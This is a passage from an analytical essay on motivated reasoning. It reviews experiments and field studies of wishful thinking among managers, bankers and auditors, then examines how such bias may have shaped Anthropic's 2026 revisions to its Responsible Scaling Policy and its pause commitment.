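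Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had changed their minds. They became less confident in their choice as the bad news increased, but those who saw the most were more confident again, probably because most of them had switched to someone else.

The experiment shows that people stop defending a favorite when there is enough bad news, even if they ignore the first few items. But its percentages don't apply to executives, because liking a politician isn't a factual belief, and a voter who disagrees with a candidate on one issue in eight may reasonably go on liking them.

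Simple arithmetic explains why a growing pile of evidence should be harder to dismiss. Suppose that one study in five reaches the wrong conclusion by bad luck. Someone who dislikes a study's result can reasonably say that it might be one of those. If five independent studies all reach the same unwelcome result, the chance that bad luck misled every one of them is:

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,000. But a person who judges each new study without considering the earlier ones can use the same excuse five times, and it will sound equally reasonable each time. So contrary evidence restrains people much better if they, or somebody else, keep count of the excuses.

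Research on public opinion also suggests that evidence can change beliefs people are motivated to hold. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which more information had this effect, especially when it was clear that scientists agreed. They add that information alone often has only a limited effect, perhaps because it doesn't address the identity or worldview behind the belief. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, found that both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans when nothing in the setting provoked an emotional reaction. If leaders react the same way, a critic who first accuses them of bad faith may make the evidence that follows less persuasive.

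### Paying people to be right

Most economic models of self-deception predict that people will be less biased when mistakes have worse consequences. Engelmann and colleagues tested this by varying the bonus for a correct answer. Within each experiment, the larger bonus was between 20 and 200 times the smaller one. In the first three experiments, the larger bonus didn't reduce wishful thinking. In the second, for example, the gap between safe and threatening patterns was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8.

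When more money was at stake, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate, because extra effort doesn't help much with a pattern that has already disappeared. The researchers calculated that wishful thinking cost participants in the second experiment up to about £0.87 each, or roughly ten minutes' pay.

The fourth experiment used a task where effort does help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. Across all participants, larger bonuses slightly improved accuracy but didn't clearly reduce wishful thinking. They did reduce it among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking whatever the bonus. This suggests that money helps when it leads people to get better evidence. The result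 is only suggestive, though, because participants chose whether to count, and larger bonuses clearly reduced wishful thinking in only one of the three groups.

Earlier studies also differ on whether rewards reduce bias. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which rewards of up to $50 failed to correct football fans' excessive hopes for their team, and a 2020 study in which incentives reduced bias in what people remembered. The debaters' results are closer to those of the 2012 study, since raising the prize to €50 did not make them less biased about the facts.

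To explain their results, the researchers suggest that self-deception costs people nothing up to a certain point and is impossible beyond it. This is very close to Kunda's plausibility constraint, and it differs from models in which each further step away from the truth costs a little more. The difference matters when the stakes are high. In the product example, suppose that approval is worth B to the executive, and that raising the forecast from 10% to t% has a psychological cost of c/2 × (t − 10)². The executive will raise the forecast if B is larger than this cost, so the highest hurdle they can clear is:

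10 + √(2B/c)

If B is 8 and c is 1, the executive can justify a forecast of up to 14%. If the company then quadruples what the executive gains from a launch, B becomes 32 and the limit rises to 18%, so the executive can now justify the product that they couldn't justify before. But if the evidence sets a hard limit of 14%, a larger reward makes no difference.

The laboratory results are closer to a hard limit. When the researchers raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, participants felt more anxious, but their wishful thinking increased by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. However, executives may have far more than £5 at stake, and unlike the participants, they can pay for more analysis until some of it supports them. Higher stakes might then increase bias even if each person's limit is fixed, because the company would spend more on finding justifications.

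### Whether skill at argument widens the limit

Engelmann and colleagues found that some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others, at least within a single session. A person's bias in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. This seems to conflict with the studies that found no stable traits behind motivated reasoning, though a tendency that lasts for an hour of looking at patterns may not extend to politics or business.

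Skilled reasoners might be more biased than other people because they can justify more conclusions. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motivated reasoning does not result from stupidity, and that goals can bias slow, careful reasoning as well as quick gut reactions.

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about numbers. Suppose that 300 cities banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and crime fell in 225 of them. Among 125 cities without a ban, crime fell in 105. Crime therefore fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, which counts against the ban, although at first glance the ban seems to work because crime fell in far more cities that had one. Kahan and his colleagues found that people who were good with numbers tended to work this out when the first impression went against their politics,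 but were more likely to stop there when it suited them. People who were bad with numbers often got it wrong either way. As a result, the most numerate people disagreed most along political lines.

Later studies have not consistently found this. Celniker's results were mixed, and McKenna and Dunning explained theirs differently. One attempt to replicate Kahan's result found bias in general but no extra bias among the most numerate. When participants in that study had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

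Reasoning skill probably helps people think of more justifications, but it also helps them see when a justification is bad. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether anything makes them consider the other side. The evidence better supports Kahan's more modest claim, that intelligence doesn't protect people from bias, than the claim that it makes them more biased. So there is little reason to suspect chief executives of more bias just because they are clever. They may not need the skill themselves, since they employ lawyers and analysts who can build a case for them.

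### Where distortion should be largest

If evidence does limit wishful thinking in this way, people should distort their beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous and they decide for themselves what counts as good enough. Slow feedback should make this worse. Last month's sales rule out most flattering forecasts for next month, while a ten-year forecast can stay defensible for most of that time. Engelmann's participants didn't find out after each answer whether they were right, and they were still showing wishful thinking late in the experiments.

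Forecasts of AI risk have all these features, because experts interpret the evidence very differently, the worst outcomes may be years away, and companies largely write their own standards, including their capability thresholds.

Slack shows how far a belief could move, but not which way. The same ambiguous evidence lets one person conclude that a project is safe and another that it is a disaster, and an honest person may hold either view. Kahan warns in Discover that talk of motives easily becomes circular, as when someone says that a person believes something because it is useful and offers its usefulness as proof. Measuring the slack is one way to avoid this, because an outsider can judge how ambiguous a question is without knowing what the executive wants to be true. If executives were just as biased about next month's sales as about the distant future, that would be good evidence that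 the plausibility constraint matters less than Kunda thought.

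## Whether experience, money and feedback remove the bias in managers

A skeptic could reasonably expect the bias seen in laboratory experiments to disappear among executives. Participants in those experiments usually have a few minutes to answer an unfamiliar question and a few dollars to gain from getting it right, while executives have spent years making business judgments and can lose their careers over a bad one. Managers who make the same forecast every quarter find out how often they were too hopeful, a large bonus gives them a reason to care, and a company can fire those who keep fooling themselves.

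Some laboratory evidence suggests that experience reduces the bias. More experienced debaters, for example, were less biased about the facts, though not about their side's chances. But people learn from practice only if they remember how things turned out, and a few researchers have checked whether working managers remember.

### Store managers who know their rank

In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. Each ran a separate store with about 14 employees. Every quarter, the company ranked the managers on profit, sales growth, a score from an undercover customer and a review by a regional manager. It adjusted the profit targets for location, so a manager with a bad site could still do well. A typical manager in the top fifth earned a bonus of about 36% of base quarterly salary, compared with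 13% in the bottom fifth.

Each manager received a table showing everyone's rank, and then discussed the results with a senior manager. Few executives get feedback this good. The company also held parties for the managers near the top, so a good rank brought pride as well as money.

At regular company meetings in late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter. Managers earned about $22 for a correct prediction, and the researchers promised not to show anyone's answers to the company. A third of the managers predicted the top fifth, and only about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. 47% did worse than they had predicted, and 17% did better.

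Predictions that turn out too high don't by themselves prove bias. Suppose a manager has a 30% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 17.5% chance of finishing in each of the other fifths. The top fifth is the best guess, but the manager will finish lower 70% of the time. If many managers are in this position, most will finish lower than they predicted even though none made a mistake. When Huffman and colleagues applied a statistical test to the predictions and final results alone, they couldn't rule out that the managers had all reasoned correctly.

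They therefore used the company's records to work out what each manager should have predicted. Their main model used a manager's results from earlier quarters, so it covered only the 77 managers with long enough records. Of these, 48% predicted a better fifth than the model did, 21% predicted a worse one, and 31% agreed with it. On average, the managers were about half a step too optimistic on the five-step scale.

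Managers could have learned from past results, which were a useful guide to future ones. A manager in the bottom fifth had a 43% chance of being there again the next quarter and only a 5% chance of reaching the top fifth. But the more experienced managers did not make better predictions. Those with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth about 36% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with more. The researchers calculated that two years should have been enough to correct even fairly extreme overconfidence.

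### What the managers remembered

The researchers also asked the managers to recall their rank from the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. Managers earned $1.50 if they got within ten places. Those with the best ranks remembered them accurately. Many more of those with lower ranks made mistakes, mostly flattering ones. Overall, 56% recalled a rank that was more than ten places too good, and 24% recalled one more than ten places too bad. On average, managers remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had.

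The same pattern appeared in the middle of the ranking, where managers could err in either direction, and not only at the very bottom, where they could hardly have remembered anything worse. But their actual performance limited what they remembered. Those who had done better generally remembered doing better (the correlation was 0.71), as we would expect from Kunda's plausibility constraint.

Managers with flattering memories were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. That figure comes from only 75 managers and is quite uncertain. But Huffman and colleagues analyzed the link in 42 ways, and 41 of the estimates were in the same direction and 30 were statistically significant.

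A simple example shows how a few false memories can cancel out years of feedback. Suppose that strong managers finish in the top half of the ranking in 70% of quarters, and weak managers in 30%. A new manager is 90% sure of being strong, which is odds of 9 to 1. Over the next eight quarters, this manager finishes in the top half twice and in the bottom half six times. Each good quarter multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each bad one by 3/7, so the odds should fall to:

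9 × (3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.30

The manager should now be only 23% sure of being strong. But if they remember two of the six bad quarters as good ones, they recall four good quarters and four bad ones, which cancel out and leave them 90% sure. After eight more quarters like these, they would be about 1% sure if they remembered accurately, but still 90% sure if they kept making the same error. The manager updates correctly on what they remember, but more experience doesn't help because they misremember each new set of results in the same way.

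### Whether a wish caused the overconfidence

The managers may have had good reasons for optimism that their past ranks don't show. Someone who had excelled in an earlier job could reasonably start out confident, though that confidence should have faded as ordinary results came in. Others might have known about a coming change, such as a competitor closing. Huffman and colleagues calculated which pattern of private information would best explain the predictions. Including it in the model made little difference, lowering the share of managers who looked overconfident from 45% to 43% and the share who looked underconfident from 26% to 25%. Weak good news could make many people slightly more hopeful, but many of these managers had past ranks that pointed clearly to one fifth of the ranking, so only strong news should have changed their prediction. Strong good news can't be common among people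 who reason correctly, because private information should leave their expectations unchanged on average.

The researchers also tested simpler explanations. More managers predicted a better result than their most common past one (43%) than a worse one (25%), so they weren't just repeating their usual result. Only 11% put themselves in the top fifth when a question about a math task used the same layout, so they weren't carelessly ticking the top box either. They had little reason to show off, because their answers were confidential and a wrong guess cost them money.

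When the researchers added biased memory to their model, it fit the managers' predictions much better, and they could no longer reject it statistically. In the version that fit best, 40% of the managers believed their flattering memories, 31% knew their memories were biased and allowed for it, and 29% remembered accurately. These shares are rough because the researchers classified each manager by the assumption that best matched a single prediction.

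Huffman and colleagues could not rule out some explanations other than wishful thinking. Managers may start out overconfident and then learn too little from feedback of any kind, just as people in the experiments with colored chips changed their minds too slowly. Bad managers may lack the skill to see that they are bad at their jobs. Someone who is completely certain of their own ability will never learn otherwise, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

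Causation might also run from overconfidence to memory. A manager who has forgotten a rank has to guess it, and an overconfident manager will guess too high. Flattering memories and overconfident forecasts would then be correlated even if no manager wanted to forget anything.

An experiment in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) is harder to explain this way. Participants got feedback on a test of cognitive ability. They remembered it accurately right afterward, but a month later their memories were biased. Good feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs about themselves, while the effect of bad feedback faded. If people had simply forgotten the feedback and gone back to their old opinions, the effect of good feedback should have faded too.

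The delay may be one reason studies of good and bad news disagree, since researchers who measure beliefs right after the news could miss a bias that takes weeks to develop. It is also a problem for companies, because an executive who accepts a bad report with apparent sincerity in a meeting may, by the end of the next month, be planning as though the report never existed.

### When money and records help

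Zimmermann also found that people were less biased when they had an incentive to be accurate, though larger bonuses made no clear difference in most of Engelmann's experiments on wishful thinking. People may be able to recover a memory by trying harder, but they can't look again at a pattern that has vanished from the screen. The store managers had only $1.50 to gain from remembering correctly, so a larger reward might have improved their answers. However, their quarterly bonuses already gave them a reason to know where they stood, and most still remembered incorrectly.

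Investors make similar mistakes about their own money. In an article for The Conversation, researchers describe three studies they ran with about 900 investors. In one, they asked 401 investors to recall their most important trades of the past year and then look up the real figures. On average, the investors overestimated the return on their biggest trade by 4.3 percentage points and on the next biggest by 7.1. Those with the rosiest memories tended to be the most confident of beating the market, and they traded the most. In the second study, investors were much more likely to forget their losses than their gains.

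For the third study, the researchers recruited 366 more investors and asked half of them to check their financial statements before making a forecast. Those who checked still expected to beat the market, but by much less than the others did. So a written record helps if people look at it before they decide. The store managers also had a record, the ranking table their company sent them every quarter, but the researchers didn't let them look anything up.

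Competition may not remove overconfident managers either. At the store chain, they performed no worse overall than the others. They seem to have made higher profits but got lower customer service scores. They hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which would save on wages and might also explain the lower scores. In a separate experiment, they were more willing to pay to choose which of two puzzles a worker would try to solve, although the puzzles were equally hard and the worker could have chosen. The sample is small for testing this, but a company that looked only at overall results would have had no reason to replace these managers.

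### Bankers who bought houses

The store managers were judging their own performance, whereas an AI executive's convenient belief is more likely to be about the world, such as whether a pause would do harm. The people who sold mortgage securities before 2008 are a closer match. Their business, securitization, bundled home loans and sold shares in them to investors. A nationwide fall in house prices would put it in serious trouble.

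After the housing crash, many people suspected that bankers had seen it coming and kept selling anyway. In emails disclosed in lawsuits, some of them called their own products garbage. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested the suspicion by looking at what such bankers did with their own homes.

A banker's optimism at work is weak evidence of belief, because the job rewards it. Buying a home is better evidence, because a home usually makes up a large part of a family's wealth and no employer pays people to overspend on one. Suppose a banker bought a second home for $1 million in 2006, using $250,000 of savings and a loan for the rest. If its price fell by 30%, the banker would lose $300,000, which is more than the savings put in. Someone who expected a crash could avoid this loss by not buying. Cheng and colleagues think homes are also more revealing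 than shares in a banker's own firm, because people may keep those shares out of loyalty.

The researchers picked 400 mid-level securitization managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their homes through public records. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom, so comparing them with the managers helps show whether the managers were just spending large bonuses on homes.

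The securitization managers bought more housing during the boom, especially second homes and more expensive replacement homes. They did this more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Over the decade, their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers. Managers at firms that sold the securities, and at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis, had particularly poor results.

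Bénabou, relying on a 2012 version of this research, described the managers as slower than others to sell when prices fell. But in the published version, the managers sold homes they had bought between 2004 and 2006 more aggressively than both other groups did from 2007 to 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of this research "somewhat flimsy". People buy houses to live in and to impress their friends, so someone might expect a crash and still want a mansion. A few such people don't refute a comparison of the managers' average behavior with that of analysts and lawyers, who like big houses too. Cheng and colleagues also concentrated on second homes and upgrades, which are easier to put off. But they couldn't see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have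 protected themselves by betting against housing elsewhere.

The emails are also compatible with what the managers did with their own houses, because a trader could know that one bundle of loans was garbage without expecting house prices to fall everywhere at once. Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their results what the managers thought of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit, because the managers weren't subprime borrowers.

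So these managers probably believed what their industry said about house prices in general. Their house purchases don't show whether they believed it because it suited them. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who processed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests that the hype may have blinded bankers to warning signs they could otherwise have seen. It is also possible that people who were already optimistic about house prices were more likely to go into these jobs.

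To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study people who understood housing but didn't work in securitization. In their early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than securitization managers did. This hints that informed people could see some of the danger. But real estate lawyers also earn more when housing booms, so they had a motive for optimism too, and they may have known more about their local markets than bankers who dealt in bundles of distant loans.

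### Auditors who work for a client

Researchers can randomly assign auditors to a client, which they can't do with careers in mortgage finance. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases, chosen to have no clear answer under the accounting rules. In one, a company paid $200 million for a losing football team whose debts were larger than its assets, and recorded $212 million of "goodwill" as an asset.

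Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half read that they were working for a potential outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Age and years of experience made no difference.

Because the auditors were assigned to groups at random, their prior beliefs can't explain the gap. But the gap was small, and when the auditors gave their own figures for the accounts, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful, since their consent form mentioned bias and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Real clients might have had more influence, because auditors know them personally and want to keep their business.

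The auditors may have favored their client knowingly. To find out whether people come to believe the judgments they make for a client, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with paid volunteers who weren't auditors. In each, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately wrote down their own estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million.

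In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same information. They knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the experts'. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

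Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from their client's success, but they were biased too. Those who earned more when their client did well were not clearly more biased. Moore and colleagues suggest that people recognize the influence of money more easily than that of a relationship. That would fit the view that identity matters more than pay, but the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions and could have missed a fairly large effect of money. The agents may also have repeated in private a figure they had defended in public, to avoid seeming inconsistent. The researchers note that this pressure would probably be stronger on working professionals.

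In an earlier article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their realizing it. If they are right, heavier penalties for fraud will do little about this bias, because people who think they are being honest don't expect to be punished. But participants in the experiments faced no legal penalty for a wrong answer, so we don't know how much the threat of a lawsuit makes real auditors check their own judgment.

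### Studies of chief executives

There is some less direct evidence about chief executives themselves. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, who classed the heads of large American companies as overconfident if they repeatedly failed to reduce how much of their own wealth depended on their company. For example, some held on to stock options they could have cashed in. These executives tended to invest more when the company had plenty of cash and to cut back when they would have had to raise money from outsiders, as if they thought investors undervalued the company.

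This test is similar to the one with bankers' houses, but weaker, because a chief executive who sells shares alarms investors and may look disloyal to the staff, while nobody reads a banker's house purchase that way. Some chief executives will therefore keep their shares without believing that the price will rise.

In 1983 James Bettman and Barton Weitz reported that, in letters to shareholders, executives attributed bad results to outside causes more than they did good results. Executives write these letters to reassure investors, often with help from their staff, so the explanations may be strategic and not what the executives believe. Even sincere explanations might not come from motivated reasoning, since Miller and Ross's objection to the early research on self-serving explanations applies here too.

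### How far these people are from a chief executive

A chief executive who decides whether to pause a major project is in a very different position from a store manager predicting a rank. The store managers had a number that nobody could dispute, four times a year. A chief executive may make only one such decision and never find out what would have happened otherwise. The manager in the earlier example, who began 90% sure of being strong, should still be 79% sure after a single bad quarter:

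(9 × 3/7) / (9 × 3/7 + 1) ≈ 0.79

Even an executive with a perfect memory would learn little from one failure, and less if it was unclear whether the project had failed. If bias survives among the store managers, it should survive at least as well where feedback is this poor. But the store managers were rating themselves, and people may be more biased about themselves than about technology or policy.

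The securitization managers are closer to AI executives in that their industry also relied on an untested belief about the future. But they could watch market prices every day, whereas an executive judging the effects of a pause has nothing comparable. They were also mid-level employees. Cheng and colleagues chose them partly because they were nearer to the housing market than their bosses. The researchers note that the head of JP Morgan Chase learned fairly late about the large positions behind its "London Whale" trading losses in 2012. Top executives get much of their information from subordinates, so they may inherit their subordinates' bias on top of their own.

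The auditors show how experts judge an ambiguous question for someone with a stake in it. Their assignment lasted only as long as a questionnaire, and they had no money in the company and no part in its past decisions. A founder has had the role, the money and a part in the decisions for years, which probably makes the effect larger. But the auditors answered alone and quickly, while a major corporate decision may take months and pass through a board, lawyers and staff who disagree. Such a review can expose a weak argument if those people are free to object, but advisers who want to please the chief executive may only make it look stronger.

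How people become chief executives probably also matters. Suppose 200 equally talented people consider starting a company that has a one-in-ten chance of success. The 100 who overestimate their chances go ahead, and the 100 realists take safer jobs. About ten of the founders end up running a large company. All ten were overconfident, and their success seems to show they were right. Real founders vary more than this, and some know the odds are poor when they start. But experience can reinforce overconfidence among the executives who remain, because the people who learned from failure have left the business.

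Most of these differences suggest that a chief executive's one-off strategic judgment is more biased than a store manager's forecast, though nobody has measured how much more. Even if the average bias is larger, we can infer little from it about a particular executive. At the store chain, where researchers could check every prediction against years of results, about half of the managers were realistic or too pessimistic.

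## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment as a test case

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 left more public evidence than most corporate decisions do. The company publishes every version of its policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote a long defense of it and then answered critics on LessWrong. Outsiders can therefore check much of what people said and when.

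### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first RSP, Anthropic listed levels of model ability and the safeguards each would need. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes filters to stop people from using a model to help make chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached the next level of ability before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and release. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 mostly undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

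The pause commitment always had an exception for what rivals might do. According to GovAI, a footnote in the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

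The 2023 exception applied only if a rival was close to causing a disaster. By late 2024 it required only that a rival be careless and about as advanced as Anthropic, which is fairly common in a competitive industry.

Other amendments also gave the company more discretion. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what the ASL-3 security standard had to prevent. But Anthropic also extended the policy, adding a threshold in 2024 for models that speed up AI research and one in 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programs.

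### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards aren't ready. It also moved a security standard, protection strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, to the industry recommendations.

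Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. It makes no such promise when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation it expects.

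The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. A model crossed the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. GovAI notes that Anthropic had previously used this measure for the higher threshold, so the lower one disappeared, along with its requirement for a written explanation.

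Some readers found the new wording unclear, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that crossing the threshold requires progress itself to double, not just researchers' productivity. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a normal year. A year with twice the progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Models could therefore make researchers much more productive without crossing the threshold. However, Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

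In return for these changes, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its goals. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers extremely capable models and omits information that matters for judging the risk. GovAI complains that without such a review, the company will be "grading its own homework".

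METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did review part of the first report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and showed it a draft of an internal review. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public. Other outsiders can't check that evidence.

The Roadmap goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. This shows that a public goal can lead a company to do the work without the threat of a pause. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would meet a goal that seriously hurt its business, because Anthropic picks goals it thinks it can achieve.

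### The company's reasons

Anthropic says its thresholds were much harder to recognize than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

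Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but the US government put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

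The company's remaining reason is that a pause could do harm if careful developers fell behind. Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that a company which paused on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leading company can most credibly propose an end to the race, so a company that drops back loses influence over the others.

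These are serious reasons, but critics have replied to them. GovAI argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that under the European Union's code of practice, developers agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and asked what further regulation Anthropic was waiting for. Another argued that if nobody can measure the risk, no company can know it is acting safely, which seems like a reason for more caution.

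### When a finding would stop the company

Karnofsky describes how the old RSP affected the company's judgment of risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require Anthropic to slow down or stop alone. Staff expected this to be extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. Karnofsky writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, and he later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

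Some of this effect doesn't require self-deception, because people reasonably want more evidence before they take an expensive step. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real danger. Declaring that the model has crossed is worthwhile if:

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose missing a real danger would do 9 units of harm. If declaring a model over the threshold leads only to better filters, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm, and the company should make the declaration once the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. If the declaration leads to a long pause, and a false alarm would do 27 units of harm, the company should wait until that chance is above 75%. A model with a 40% chance of being dangerous would then count as over the threshold only in the first case. So an outsider learns less from hearing that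 a model is under a threshold when crossing it has severe consequences.

Wanting to avoid a pause adds to this problem. Staff may overestimate C by treating the company's losses as the world's, and may also underestimate p. If the evidence supports any figure from 60% to 80%, someone who dreads a pause can settle on 70% and feel they have been fair.

Anthropic's actions in 2025 fit this account. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, without waiting for proof that the risk was high. It could be cautious because, according to the company, the burden of the safeguards was reasonable.

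GovAI points out that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for careless rivals, staff would instead have had an incentive to argue that their model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot. Even true claims like this can mislead. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can say that its own contribution is small, but together they add 10 points. Each company would also have a motive to believe that its rivals are more reckless than they are.

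Version 3.0 reduces the pressure to deny that a model is dangerous, because admitting it no longer triggers a pause. But the incentive that GovAI describes remains, because the company can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must now approve the report.

A critic on LessWrong drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account, arguing that if the prospect of a pause pressured staff to misjudge the risk, people should doubt whether Anthropic can govern itself at all. The critic added that the company had responded by committing itself to even less. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure doesn't imply a failure of governance, since people regularly feel pressure not to admit mistakes. That is true, but most people who feel such pressure aren't deciding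 whether a potentially catastrophic technology is safe.

### Moves toward slowing down

Later versions of the policy restored a little of the old caution. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification of what was already true. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

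The larger change came in the fall, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the past few months he had become convinced that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. In October, Anthropic said it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

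Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item that relays a Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic activated part of its RSP just before its shares went on sale. If so, the company drew attention to a safety concern at an awkward time. Karnofsky would predict this, now that such an admission has milder consequences for the company.

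Then, on November 30, Amodei announced the delay to the next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company had moved the start of the main phase of training from November to January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

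This is easier to reconcile with what Kaplan told TIME nine months earlier than it first appears, because a delay of six weeks or so is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, especially for a company that is ahead. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, and thought that this and its plan to sell shares were reasons not to let Amodei decide how fast the industry should go. A general slowdown would suit the leader because it might make it harder for others to catch up, whereas slowing down alone would give them time to do so.

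The delay also fits Karnofsky's statement in February that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. An Anthropic employee added in the discussion that if the company did pause, it would be because it thought at the time that pausing was a good idea. That seems to be roughly what happened with the delay, on a small scale.

### Sincere revision or convenient conclusion

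The five tests for separating a wish from a prior belief give mixed results here.

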